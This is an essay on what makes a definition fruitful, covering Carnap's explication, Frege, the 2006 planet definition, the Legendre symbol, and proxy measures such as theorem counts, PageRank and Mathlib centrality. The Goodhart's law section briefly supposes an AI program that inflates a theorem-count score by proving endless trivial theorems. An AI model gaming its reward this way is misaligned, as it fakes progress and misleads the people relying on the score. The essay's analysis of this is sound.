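# Measuring the fruitfulness of a definition, and what goes wrong when the measure is optimized

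## Definitions, fruitfulness and proxies

A definition fixes the meaning of a word or symbol. What makes it good depends on what people want it for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a commission that defines a border aims at precision, a court that defines "person" at fairness, a lexicographer at accuracy, and a mathematician who defines "group" at fecundity. Philosophers usually call the mathematician's standard *fruitfulness*. A fruitful definition helps people find laws, prove theorems or explain things, and gets them further than a rival definition, or none, would have.

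Scientists and mathematicians readily praise definitions for their fruitfulness, mostly in hindsight, but fruitfulness is hard to measure. One can count the theorems that mention a definition, the experiments that rely on it or the papers that cite it, but these counts are only proxies for the advance that the definition made possible. Measurement is harder when the definition is new and there is nothing yet to count. It is harder still when somebody builds a machine to produce definitions and rewards it for a high score.

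### Explication and its four requirements

Much of the modern discussion starts from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1950), who discusses *explication* in *O explikaci*, the Czech edition of the opening chapter of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Explication means replacing a vague concept (the *explicandum*) with a more exact one (the *explicatum*) for a theoretical purpose. For example, the chemist's "sodium chloride" is an explicatum for the cook's "salt". The replacement applies only where theory needs it, so people can still ask for salt at the dinner table, as Pinder (2017) notes in *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?*

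Since the explicandum is vague, nobody can state the problem of replacing it exactly. Carnap concluded that it makes little sense to ask whether an explicatum is correct. One can ask how satisfactory it is, and whether it serves better than another. He set four requirements:

1. *Similarity.* In most cases where people used the explicandum, they can use the explicatum instead. Carnap allowed considerable differences.
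2. *Exactness.* Explicit rules govern the use of the explicatum and give it a place in a system of scientific concepts.
3. *Fruitfulness.* The explicatum helps people to state many general truths, which are empirical laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical.
4. *Simplicity.* The explicatum is as simple as the other requirements permit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, points out that all four criteria are matters of degree. Simplicity matters least, because scientists accept complicated concepts that work and prefer the simpler of two only when both are about equally promising. Pinder reports that most commentators put fruitfulness first.

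Fruitfulness can conflict with similarity, as Carnap's example of "fish" shows. The word once meant, roughly, an animal that lives in water, so whales and seals counted as fish. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills, which Carnap labels *piscis*. Discoveries about animals gave them the reason, but they were changing a rule of language rather than correcting an error about whales. They could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales, and it would have been closer to ordinary usage. But animals that live in water have little else in common, so few general statements hold of all of them, whereas many hold of *piscis*.

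The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to the whole procedure. He argued that replacing the concept in which a philosophical problem was framed changes the subject instead of solving the problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words, and that a problem which disappears under a clearer concept was never a real one. His answer may be fair for some problems but too hasty for others. Either way, Strawson's objection explains why the list includes similarity. Fruitfulness alone does not limit how far a new concept can depart from the original question.

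### From "warmer" to "temperature"

Carnap's fullest example is the replacement of "warmer" by "temperature". Before people had thermometers, they compared things by touch, and "x is warmer than y" meant that x felt warmer. Temperature is a number read off an instrument. The two usually agree, but a moderately heated room may feel cool to someone coming from an overheated one and warm to the same person coming in from the cold, while the thermometer shows the same figure both times. People then say that they were mistaken about the room, not that the thermometer was wrong, which shows that the meaning of "warmer" has changed.

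The thermometer also detects differences that the skin cannot. One could define temperature so that two bodies have the same temperature whenever they feel the same. Carnap observes that this concept would match the explicandum more closely but would complicate both the measurements and the laws.

The concept of temperature is useful because it appears in scientific laws. Carnap says that it occurs in many important ones but names none. Pinder names the ideal gas law, usually written PV = nRT, which says that the pressure of a gas times its volume equals the amount of gas times a constant times its temperature, measured from absolute zero. With this law we can calculate that the pressure in a sealed, rigid tank rises by a tenth when the gas is heated from 300 to 330 kelvin, which we couldn't do if we knew only that the gas had become warmer.

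An exact definition can still be unfruitful. Carnap notes that psychologists have sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of a test, looked for laws connecting it with other quantities, found none, and dropped the concept as unfruitful. He imagines the same happening to temperature. If physicists could measure the expansion of mercury just as well as they do, but no important law contained the resulting number, they would have rejected temperature and made do with an exact version of "warmer". The definition of temperature would be word for word the same as the real one, and only the world would be different, so nobody could tell whether the definition was fruitful just by reading it.

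Carnap counts a concept as fruitful if it is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements". Koch, in *Carnapian Explications, Experimental Philosophy, and Fruitful Concepts*, finds this standard too narrow for inquiries into justice or knowledge, and several philosophers have proposed replacements. But fruitfulness is hard to measure on any of these accounts. The difficulty is clearest in mathematics, where it can't be attributed to empirical facts such as those about mercury.

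### What a definition adds

Take a language L with its axioms and rules of proof, and add a new term by an *explicit definition*, which equates the new term with an expression that people already understand. Call the enlarged language L+. Logicians ask two things of such a definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both in exact form:

- *Eliminability*: for every formula of L+ there is a formula of L that is provably equivalent to it in L+.
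- *Conservativeness*: every formula of L that one can prove in L+ one can already prove in L.

In *On Rigorous Definitions*, the logician Nuel Belnap (1993) derives the pair from the single idea that a definition should explain all of a word's meaning and do nothing more. If it explains all the meaning, one can always manage without the word. If it does nothing more, it yields no new facts about the old subject matter. In his example of a violation, a gang member introduces the word "noid" by announcing that every guy across Divider Street is a noid and that every noid is a born loser. Anyone who accepts this can infer that every guy across the street is a born loser. Unless the gang already believed that, the announcement was an assertion presented as a definition.

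A slip in notation can do worse damage. "G(x) means that x is greater than 3 and less than 10" is harmless, but "G(x) means that x is greater than y and less than 10" doesn't specify y. The number 5 then has the property G when y is 1 but not when y is 7. The definition therefore implies both that 5 has G and that it doesn't, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

A proper explicit definition does nothing of the kind, and it is easy to see why. Euclid's theorem says that there are infinitely many primes. Wherever "prime" occurs in the theorem or its proof, write instead "a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide". The sentences get longer, every step remains valid, and at the end stands a proof of the same fact without the word. The same unwinding works for any explicit definition and any proof. (If the new term is a name, one must first prove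 that exactly one thing answers to the description. Otherwise the definition smuggles in a claim that the thing exists.)

An explicit definition therefore doesn't let us prove any new statements in the old vocabulary, so we can't use the set of provable statements in that vocabulary to tell a good definition from a bad one.

Hardly anyone believes that all definitions are equally valuable. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, in *Principia Mathematica*, their attempt to derive mathematics from logic, called definitions "strictly speaking, typographical conveniences". Yet they also wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* quotes, that "the definitions are what is most important" in what follows. The two remarks are compatible because conservativeness is about what one could prove with unlimited patience and paper, which mathematicians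 don't have. Suppose that each definition in a chain uses the one before it twice. To write out the twentieth in the original vocabulary, someone would have to copy the first definition's text 524,288 times. Nobody would find or recognize a theorem about such an expression. The value of a definition must lie in what people notice, state and prove once they have it. That depends on the people as much as on logic, and the logical criteria don't show how to measure it.

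### Frege's boundaries

The German logician Gottlob Frege thought he could say which definitions have this value. His answer, in section 88 of *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), compares defining a concept to drawing lines on a map, a comparison that Schirn traces through Frege's writings in *Frege on the Purpose and Fruitfulness of Definitions*. Many definitions merely list properties, and anything that has all of them falls under the new concept. In Kant's example, gold is a yellow metal. Such a definition encloses an area with lines that were already on the map. The definition of a continuous function, by contrast, draws a new line. It links known concepts with "for every", "not" and "if" in a way that no list of properties can: for every margin of error in the output, however small, there is a margin in the input that keeps the output within it.

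Frege wrote that what follows from a fruitful definition "cannot be inspected in advance". He held that the conclusions are contained in the definitions as plants are in their seeds, not as beams are in a house. He considered a definition worthless if one could leave it out without breaking any proof.

Frege did not keep to this position. In 1879 he had held that nothing follows from a definition that could not be derived without it, and by 1903 he had returned to that view, writing in *Foundations of Geometry* (in English translation) that "No definition extends our knowledge". The later view is right as a claim about derivability, and it amounts to conservativeness. The 1884 view is better read as a claim about discovery, and as such it has some merit.

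However, it does not work as a test. Combining "for every" and "there is" at random can produce any number of definitions that draw new boundaries but pick out nothing of interest. And Carnap's *piscis* is defined by a plain list of marks (cold blood, a backbone, gills), yet it proved very fruitful in zoology. Frege was writing about logic and mathematics, where observed facts cannot make a list of marks fruitful, so *piscis* does not refute his claim about those fields. It does show that the form of a definition is an unreliable guide to its fruitfulness. If Frege's comparison to seeds is right, the most valuable definitions are also those whose consequences are hardest to foresee.

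### Proxies for fruitfulness

A *proxy* is something people measure in place of what they care about but cannot measure, hoping the two are correlated. Most proxies for fruitfulness are based on a definition's *downstream use*, meaning its use in later statements, proofs, experiments or definitions.

Mathematics has unusually good records of how its definitions are used. Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics for Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). Each definition and theorem in Mathlib is written as code that refers to the earlier items it needs, so a program can list everything that depends on a given definition.

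A count of that kind is a *score after use*, based on what others later did with the definition. A *score at proposal* is based on what is available before anyone has used the definition, such as its length or a language model's rating of it. A score after use reflects real events, but it comes late, and an author's fame or a field's size can inflate it. A score at proposal comes in time to guide a choice, but it is a forecast, and Carnap's imaginary physicists show how much a forecast can miss when it rests on the wording alone.

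For most of history the distinction mattered little. Whoever proposed a definition had usually worked with it for some time, and wrote it down with some theorem or experiment in mind. There were few enough candidates for colleagues to try the promising ones. AI systems have changed this, because they can propose definitions faster than people can try them out. A language model can write dozens of well-formed definitions while a mathematician is still reading one, and finding out whether even one of them is fruitful may take months. Somebody has to decide which to try, and the obvious way is to score each definition when it is proposed. The score is also the obvious training target for the next system.

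### Goodhart's law

The trouble with the second job is known as *Goodhart's law*. As most people now use the term, it means that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once the measure becomes the target. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular form in a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities, writing in substance that people spoil a measure when they turn it into a target.

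In a call centre, for example, the number of calls a clerk handles in an hour is a fair sign of skill as long as nobody is watching the figure, because good clerks solve problems quickly. If the manager starts paying by the call, clerks discover that the quickest way to end a difficult call is to hang up, so the number of calls rises while the service gets worse.

The number of theorems that use a definition may track its fruitfulness fairly well among definitions that mathematicians made for their own reasons. But a program rewarded for that number does not need to find a fruitful definition. Given only "x is greater than 3 and less than 10", it can prove that 4 has the property, that 5 has it, that 11 does not, and so on without end. Each of these is a correct theorem that uses the definition, so each adds to the count.

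## What makes a definition fruitful

Carnap judged a concept's fruitfulness by how useful it is for formulating many universal statements. Pinder divides this standard into two claims. The first is that a concept is fruitful insofar as it furthers the aims of empirical and logical inquiry. The second is that such inquiry aims at universal statements, which people formulate and then test or prove. Later philosophers have mostly kept the first claim but disagreed with Carnap about what inquiry aims at.

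### From laws to goals

Universal statements are a reasonable target in mathematics and much of physics. The philosopher Philip Kitcher objects that they don't suit all of the physical sciences and suit biology, the earth sciences and the human sciences very badly. Carnap later accepted that some scientific laws are statistical, but this doesn't help a geologist who wants to know how a particular valley formed.

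An example from ecology shows the difficulty. Ecologists once spoke loosely of a "balance of nature", and *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus 2011) compares two ways of making the idea exact. Modellers call the equilibrium of a community of species *Lyapunov stable* if the community will stay as close to it as one likes, for all later time, provided that it starts close enough. This definition has a developed mathematical theory and methods for proving that a model is stable. But ecologists rarely have an accurate model of a real meadow, and without one they would have to observe the meadow indefinitely to tell whether it is stable.

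Field researchers more often use a ratio that the ecologist David Tilman proposed in 1999. It is the average total biomass of the species divided by the standard deviation of that total. Suppose two grasses each average 50 grams per square metre, with a variance of 100. If they fluctuate independently, the ratio is 100/√200, or about 7.1. If one grass does well in the years when the other does badly, so that their covariance is −80, the ratio rises to 100/√(200 − 160), or about 15.8. Justus concludes that the two definitions are fruitful in different ways. Counting universal statements would rank the one with theorems higher and would leave out most of what field researchers gain from the other.

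On Kitcher's amended account, a concept is fruitful insofar as it furthers the aim of science, which is to answer significant questions. A question may be significant for practical reasons or because people are curious about it. He would judge a definition of "gene", for instance, by whether it helps to answer four questions: whether genetics reduces to physics and chemistry, whether one can speak of a "gene for" a trait without falling into genetic determinism, how to find the genes in a fully sequenced genome, and how to rank genomes by complexity. A definition might be excellent for finding genes but useless for the other three questions.

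Pinder likes that this account gives each field a definite checklist. However, he doubts that science, or inquiry in general, has aims of its own beyond those of the people engaged in it. If it does, it isn't obvious how anyone would find out what they are.

Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck hold that the goal of an explication is new knowledge about the phenomena to which the explicandum pertains. On their view, the tension between fruitfulness and similarity is unavoidable, because an explicatum that agreed with the old concept in every respect would reveal nothing new. They don't specify which knowledge to look for, which weakens their proposal. Someone told only to produce knowledge has nothing to check a definition against, unlike Kitcher's biologist, who has a list of questions. Besides, almost any definition lets people record new facts, including very dull ones.

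On Pinder's own proposal, the *relevant-goals account*, an explicatum is fruitful to the extent that replacing the explicandum with it would help achieve the relevant theoretical goals through the ordinary course of inquiry. A goal is theoretical if reaching it would in itself improve a theory, for example by widening its scope or making it explain more. A goal is relevant if the person or institution introducing the definition does so in pursuit of it, a view Pinder calls *contextualism*. The earlier accounts then become special cases, in which the goal is to formulate universal statements, answer significant questions, or gain new knowledge.

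A definition can achieve a goal directly or be a step towards it. A good definition of "planet" gives astronomers a principled list of planets at once, but it is at best a step towards laws about planets. Measuring fruitfulness by later results can therefore undervalue a definition that settles a classification, since it may achieve its whole purpose as soon as people adopt it.

### Two definitions of a planet

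Pinder tests his account on the 2006 vote in which the International Astronomical Union, the body responsible for astronomical names, defined "planet". Until then astronomers had no agreed definition, only nine accepted examples, from Mercury to Pluto, and some clear non-examples such as the Moon.

Lists of this kind had caused trouble before. According to Soter's *What is a Planet?* (2006), astronomy textbooks listed the first four asteroids as planets for about four decades. By 1851 astronomers knew of fifteen asteroids, and listing asteroids as planets had become unwieldy. Pluto's status came into question after 1992, when astronomers began to find other icy bodies beyond Neptune, including Eris, which is more massive than Pluto.

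In simplified form, the union had two candidates before it:

- *The draft definition*: a planet orbits the Sun and is large enough for its own gravity to have made it a sphere.
- *The adopted definition*: a planet meets both of these conditions and has also cleared its neighbourhood of debris.

Pluto and Eris are planets under the draft but not under the adopted definition.

Pinder finds two relevant goals in the union's published statements. It wanted clearly defined names, and it wanted a classification that reflects what astronomers currently understand about planetary systems. On clear names he calls the contest a draw. Either definition improves on a bare list, and each contains something vague, since the draft doesn't say how round a planet must be and the adopted definition doesn't say how clear its neighbourhood must be either. On the classification he thinks the adopted definition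 wins, and his evidence is a ratio that Soter worked out:

μ = M/m

Here M is the mass of a body and m is the total mass of the other bodies that share its orbital zone. Two bodies share a zone if their orbits reach the same distance from the Sun and their periods differ by less than a factor of ten, unless a resonance between the periods keeps them from colliding. Ceres, the largest asteroid, has about a quarter of the mass of the asteroid belt, so its μ is a quarter divided by three quarters, or 0.33. The table gives some of the values Soter calculated.

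| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1,700,000 |
| Jupiter | 317.7 | 625,000 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 91,000 |
| Neptune | 17.1 | 24,000 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 5,100 |
| Ceres | 0.00015 | 0.33 |
| Eris | 0.0028 | 0.10 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 0.07 |

Mars has the lowest μ of the eight planets, and no known body has a value between those of Mars and Ceres. Soter draws the line at 100 but says any figure between about 10 and 1,000 would work as well. Differences in mass alone don't explain the gap, since Mercury is only 25 times as massive as Pluto but has a μ about a million times as large. Soter's explanation is that the eight planets finished growing and swept up or scattered nearly everything near them, while the other bodies stopped growing partway.

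Roundness has no such gap, so any boundary between round and not round would be arbitrary. The asteroid Vesta, 538 kilometres across, is clearly not a sphere, while Saturn's icy moon Mimas looks round at 395 kilometres.

Pinder concludes that the union chose the more fruitful definition. Few members probably relied on Soter's figures, since he submitted his paper in August 2006, the month of the vote. But the astronomers Alan Stern and Harold Levison had already found a gap of five orders of magnitude in a theoretical measure of how strongly a body scatters its neighbours. They still based their limit for planets on roundness, and called the bodies on either side of the gap "überplanets" and "unterplanets". The gap therefore supports the adopted definition only for people who want the word "planet" to reflect how the solar system formed.

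The draft may well be better for other purposes. A geologist who studies the interiors of large round bodies has little use for a condition about their neighbours. The adopted definition also makes a body's status depend on where it is. According to *Planetesimals To Brown Dwarfs*, an object in the asteroid belt would need about the mass of the Earth to clear the region between itself and Mars, and it is unclear whether a planet thrown out of its system would still count as a planet. Soter replies that astronomers already classify things by their surroundings. They call anything that orbits a planet a moon, even though two moons are larger than Mercury.

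The later history is mixed. The union never properly explained what clearing a neighbourhood means, a complaint that *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane* (2025) repeats, and astronomers responded with many new criteria. But a ratio like Soter's can make that condition precise with hardly any borderline cases, which nobody can do for roundness. The roundness condition may even be redundant, because a rough calculation in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015) suggests that every body that has cleared its zone is nearly round.

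The 2006 definition does not cover planets of other stars, and in 2022 a working group of the union suggested a separate definition for them. It sets an upper limit of about 13 Jupiter masses and does not depend on how an object formed. Soter wanted no upper limit and based his whole definition on formation. Astronomers chose different criteria because they needed the definition for a different purpose.

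Pinder says there is no general algorithm for comparing the fruitfulness of two definitions. Progress is usually qualitative, and two theorists who share the same goals may judge a case differently without either being mistaken. The planet case is unusually favourable because there is a striking gap in the values of μ. But μ measures planets rather than definitions, so somebody still had to judge that the gap mattered more than, for example, the convenience of geologists.

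### Who chooses the goals?

Contextualism gives whoever proposes a definition much control over the standard by which others should judge it. Pinder accepts this but points to two limits. Goals must be theoretical, so nobody can count damage to a theory as success, and there may be independent reasons to reject a goal. For example, many philosophers today would regard the project of reducing all scientific statements to statements about sense-data as a dead end. If someone redefines "object" as a first step in that project, Pinder would say that she may find a fruitful definition but has good reason not to pursue the project.

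This is sensible advice for an honest researcher but a poor scoring rule. Suppose that supporters of the draft definition had announced, after losing the vote, that their goal had always been to group together the bodies that gravity has made round. That is a legitimate theoretical goal, and the draft achieves it perfectly. Most definitions fit some respectable goal this well, so a proposer who may name the goal after writing the definition can search for one that fits.

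Pinder concedes that even the International Astronomical Union explicitly stated its goal of reflecting current understanding only when it redefined "planet". Its members were not cheating, since astronomers had been arguing about Pluto in public for years. But the example shows how easily people can formulate a goal and a definition at the same time.

Forbidding changes of goal would be a mistake, because people learn what they want by trying out definitions. Pinder expects them to revise their goals as they go. For example, Justus observes that biologists still exclude whales from Carnap's group of fish, but now mainly because of their ancestry rather than for the reason Carnap gave.

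A scoring rule can separate whether a definition serves its stated goal from whether that goal is worth pursuing. A proposer can reasonably state the goal, preferably before the results are in. But a person or program whose score depends on the answer should not also decide whether the goal was worth pursuing.

### The Legendre symbol

Mathematics has no physical measurements to check a definition against, and a definition that looks artificial can turn out to be central. Tappenden works through an example from number theory in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*.

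Take an odd prime p and ask which remainders square numbers can leave when one divides them by p. For p = 7, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. So 1, 2 and 4 are squares "modulo 7", and 3, 5 and 6 are not. In 1798 the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre turned this distinction into a function, now called the *Legendre symbol* and written here as (a/p):

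- (a/p) = 1 if a is a square modulo p and not a multiple of p;
- (a/p) = −1 if a is not a square modulo p;
- (a/p) = 0 if a is a multiple of p.

Thus (2/7) = 1, (3/7) = −1 and (14/7) = 0.

The definition seems only to group three unlike cases under one name, and it is easy to unify things that way. As Tappenden remarks, we could produce a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn by defining the concept "is a milkshake or Saturn", but we would learn nothing from it.

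Legendre's symbol makes it possible to state a famous theorem in one line. Take two different odd primes, p and q. Is p a square modulo q, and is q a square modulo p? There is no obvious reason why the two questions should have anything to do with each other. Yet the *law of quadratic reciprocity* says that they have the same answer, unless both primes leave the remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case they have opposite answers. In Legendre's notation:

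(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

For 3 and 7 the exponent is 2 × 6/4 = 3, so the right-hand side is −1. On the left, (3/7) is −1, and (7/3) is 1 because 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.

The formula also saves work. For example, it lets us find out whether 3 is a square modulo 101 without computing fifty squares. The exponent for 3 and 101 is 50, which is even, so (3/101) = (101/3). Dividing 101 by 3 leaves remainder 2, which is not a square modulo 3, so 3 is not a square modulo 101.

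The symbol also led to shorter proofs. Carl Friedrich Gauss's first proof of the law went through eight cases. In 1858 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight generalization of the symbol to reduce them to two.

Tappenden argues that mathematicians can settle whether the symbol is artificial, or just a trick that suits human beings who dislike long lists of cases, and that they have done so. Some of the evidence is elementary. According to lecture notes from CTNT (2024), a summer school in number theory at the University of Connecticut, the values 1 and −1 come from *Euler's criterion*, which states that a^((p−1)/2) and (a/p) leave the same remainder on division by p. For p = 7 the power is a cube. The cube of 2 is 8, one more than a multiple of 7, so (2/7) is 1. The cube of 3 is 27, one less than a multiple of 7, so (3/7) is −1. With 0 for the multiples of p, one formula covers all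 three of Legendre's cases. In addition, (ab/p) always equals (a/p) times (b/p). For example, neither 3 nor 5 is a square modulo 7, but their product, 15, leaves the remainder 1, which is a square.

The stronger evidence came much later. Mathematicians looked for similar laws about cubes and higher powers, which required extending the number system. Nearly two centuries after Leonhard Euler first guessed the law for squares, the search led to Emil Artin's reciprocity law, which includes the law for squares as a special case. Artin's law centres on a function called the Artin symbol, which reduces to the Legendre symbol in the quadratic case.

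Tappenden admits that one can devise generalizations of any function, most of them uninteresting. Artin's law is different because it helps explain why two unrelated primes should be connected at all. Tappenden also uses explanation to separate significant consequences from the endless trivial ones that every theorem has. A significant consequence helps answer a "why?" question that mathematicians care about. A raw count of theorems does not capture this distinction. Tappenden's account of mathematics is close to Kitcher's account of science.

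The definition, with its three cases, would have given a judge in 1798 the wrong impression. Euler's criterion was a hint that the cases belonged together, but nobody could have foreseen Artin's law.

Tappenden's other example is the definition of a prime number. The school definition is a number with exactly two divisors, 1 and itself. One can also define a prime as a number greater than 1 that, whenever it divides a product, divides at least one of the factors. The two definitions pick out the same positive whole numbers, but the properties they describe differ among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. In this system, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 still can't be broken into smaller factors, but it divides the second product without dividing either factor. Algebraic number theorists gave the name "prime" to the property about products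 because the most important facts about primes depend on it. Nobody could have found that reason by comparing which whole numbers the two definitions pick out.

Mathematicians do not all prefer the same definition, however. *Definitions in practice* (Coumans and Consoli, 2023) reports interviews with thirteen research mathematicians. One favoured the school definition of a prime number because anyone can check it by listing a number's divisors. She found the other definition unacceptable on constructive grounds, because it refers to infinitely many products and she wants mathematics to rest on what one can in principle carry out. Another said that very abstract definitions often lead to short, elegant proofs but do little for intuition. A third said that she often makes definitions for her own research and does not expect half the mathematical world to be using them in a hundred years.

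Coumans and Consoli suggest from such answers that the quality of a definition depends largely on how well it fits the context in which people use it. They contacted most of the thirteen through Dutch universities and warn against treating the answers as the views of mathematicians in general. But even a few interviews can show that competent people rank the same two definitions differently for good reasons.

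### Four requirements on a measure

A measure of fruitfulness has to compare a definition with its rivals, including having no definition. Total use is a bad guide. Astronomers have written many papers about Jupiter as a planet, but they could have written all of them under the draft definition, which also counts Jupiter as a planet. The papers relevant to the choice are those about Pluto, Eris and other bodies that the two definitions classify differently, and those that rely on the idea of a cleared neighbourhood.

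Definitions must also be compared relative to a goal. The philosopher Audrey Yap, whose work Coumans and Consoli summarize, compared the Legendre symbol with the more basic relation of leaving the same remainder. She found the symbol highly fruitful for proving the reciprocity law, and the relation more widely applicable. Giving each a single score would hide this difference, and the relation would probably score higher simply because it is used more widely.

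How much credit a definition deserves also depends on what would have happened without it. The Legendre symbol doesn't deserve credit for the law of quadratic reciprocity, even though textbooks use it to state the law. Euler had conjectured the law before Legendre introduced the symbol, and Gauss's first proof did not need it. The symbol does deserve credit for the reduction from eight cases to two, and for whatever help it gave to people looking for more general laws. How much it helped them is hard to say, because we can't know how nineteenth-century number theory would have developed without it.

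Finally, a measure should exclude accidental benefits, which is the purpose of Pinder's phrase "through the ordinary course of inquiry". A bad definition may happen to make someone look at a problem in a new and illuminating way, but that does not make it a good one. Astronomers found Pluto through this kind of luck. Early in the twentieth century they were looking for "Planet X", a body that would explain remaining irregularities in Neptune's orbit, and in 1930 the American astronomer Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto. As Soter recounts, the irregularities later proved to be illusory. Without the search for Planet X, probably nobody would have found Pluto in 1930, so the concept did make a difference. But Planet X did not exist, and Pluto was there by chance. A list of discoveries does not record why a search succeeded, so it cannot show that the concept deserves no credit.

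## Counting and weighing downstream theorems

### Trivial theorems

The simplest measure of a definition's fruitfulness is the number of theorems that use it. The example "greater than 3 and less than 10" has already shown how easy this number is to pad, but every predicate has the same weakness. For any predicate P, even one that nothing satisfies, logic alone proves "if 1 has P, then 1 has P", and the same for 2, 3 and so on. Every predicate therefore occurs in infinitely many theorems. These infinities are all the same size, because one can number all the theorems of a formal language 1, 2, 3 and so on. So counting the provable theorems that mention a predicate gives "prime" and "greater than 3 and less than 10" the same score.

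Anyone who counts theorems must therefore count within a finite collection, such as a textbook or Mathlib. The people who wrote the collection included the theorem that there are infinitely many primes and left out "if 1 is prime, then 1 is prime". The count reflects their judgment about which theorems are worth recording, but it stops doing so once someone starts adding theorems to raise the count.

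Two simple rules for excluding trivial theorems both fail. The first ignores every theorem with a short proof. It still counts a theorem made by attaching the predicate to a hard one, such as "if 5 is greater than 3 and less than 10, then Fermat's Last Theorem is true". This is as hard to prove as Fermat's Last Theorem, but the definition contributes nothing to the proof. The second rule counts only theorems that nobody could prove without the definition. Every explicit definition, good or bad, then scores zero, because the defined term can always be replaced by its definition.

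The remaining step is to give each theorem a weight and add up the weights. Suppose one definition occurs in 3 important theorems and another in 40 routine ones. If an important theorem has ten times the weight of a routine one, the scores are 30 and 40. If it has twenty times the weight, they are 60 and 40. The order changes at a ratio of 13⅓, and we can't determine from the counts whether the right ratio is above or below that. One way to set the weights is Tappenden's test of whether a theorem helps to answer a "why?" question that mathematicians care about, but someone has to apply it to each theorem. Having a program compute the weights would be more convenient.

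### Two rankings of a five-item library

One idea is to take the weights from the network of references, so that an item counts as important if important items depend on it. This sounds circular, but PageRank, the method that Sergey Brin and Larry Page devised for ranking web pages, gets round the circularity. Consider a library of five items:

- the definition of "divides";
- the definition of "prime", which refers to "divides";
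- theorem A: there are infinitely many primes;
- theorem B: between any whole number greater than 1 and its double there is a prime;
- theorem C: if a prime divides a product of two numbers, it divides one of them.

For simplicity, we ignore the proofs and everything else that the statements mention. The *usage count* of an item is the number of other items that refer to it. "Prime" has a usage count of 3, from the three theorems, and "divides" has 2, from "prime" and theorem C.

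An item's PageRank is the share of time that a reader wandering at random through the library spends on it in the long run. At each step, with probability 0.85, she follows a reference from the item she is reading, chosen at random if there are several. Otherwise, or if the item has no references, she jumps to one of the five items at random.

Nothing refers to the theorems, so she reaches them only by jumping, and each gets the same share, t. "Prime" gets t from jumps, plus 0.85 times the sum of theorem A's share, theorem B's share and half of theorem C's, for a total of t + 0.85 × 2.5t = 3.125t. "Divides" gets t from jumps, plus 0.85 times the sum of the other half of theorem C's share and the whole share of "prime", for a total of about 4.08t. The five shares must add up to 1, so t is about 0.098.

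| Item | Usage count | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| "divides" | 2 | 0.400 |
| "prime" | 3 | 0.306 |
| Theorem A | 0 | 0.098 |
| Theorem B | 0 | 0.098 |
| Theorem C | 0 | 0.098 |

The two measures rank different definitions first. PageRank favours "divides" because everything in the library about primes rests on it, which a count of direct uses misses. But PageRank also favours the most basic ideas for the same reason. In a larger library, "divides" would pass its score on to multiplication, which would pass it on to equality and the basic rules of logic. Equality could then rank first, though most mathematicians would not call it the most fruitful idea in number theory.

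### What ranks highest in Mathlib

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, applied this kind of analysis to a snapshot of the Mathlib library from 2 February 2026. They drew an arrow from each declaration (a named definition, theorem or similar item) to every declaration that its compiled statement or proof refers to. The resulting network has 308,129 declarations and about 8.4 million arrows. They ranked the declarations by usage count, PageRank and *betweenness*, which measures how many of the shortest chains of references run through a declaration.

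The table lists the five declarations with the highest usage counts, followed by some of the most used mathematical concepts.

| Declaration | What it is for | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| OfNat.ofNat | reading a numeral such as 2 as a number of the right kind | 89,936 |
| Eq.refl | everything equals itself | 69,580 |
| DFunLike.coe | treating an object as a function | 65,437 |
| Membership.mem | "is an element of" | 63,530 |
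| Eq.mpr | exchanging a statement for an equal one | 62,942 |
| CategoryTheory.Category | categories | 44,487 |
| Real | the real numbers | 26,637 |
| TopologicalSpace | topological spaces | 25,310 |
| CommRing | commutative rings | 20,837 |

The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a standard result in number theory, is not in the top hundred. Li and colleagues conclude that centrality in this network reflects the infrastructure of the language rather than mathematical relevance.

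Much of the reason is that Lean adds references that nobody typed. When a mathematician writes a + 0 = a, the compiler has to determine what kind of addition and what kind of zero are meant, and it inserts a reference for each. These inserted references make up 74.2% of all the arrows. Deleting them would help, but it would also remove some mathematics. For example, Lean often looks up the fact that the integers form a ring automatically, because mathematicians take it for granted.

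The conclusion fits raw usage counts better than it fits the other two rankings. The constructor for categories ranks first by PageRank, though it isn't among the twenty most used declarations. The top betweenness scores go to steps in the construction of the real numbers from the rationals, with π in fourth place. No declaration is in the top ten on all three lists. But PageRank's top ten also contains Eq.refl and outParam, an instruction to Lean's inference machinery. And categories come first partly because contributors to Mathlib have formalized so much category theory that one cluster of 59,724 declarations is mostly about that subject. An equally good definition in a field that few people have formalized would rank far lower.

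Theorem counts in Mathlib are misleading even though nobody is trying to inflate them. Many facts about multiplication in groups have an exact counterpart for addition, and a program writes the second version, so a definition can gain a theorem without anyone having a new idea. In some parts of the library where this program has been used heavily, between 80% and 92% of the theorems have no later use in Mathlib, compared with 44.8% across the whole library. An unused theorem may still be the reason people wanted the definition, since mathematicians often stop once they have proved what they set out to prove.

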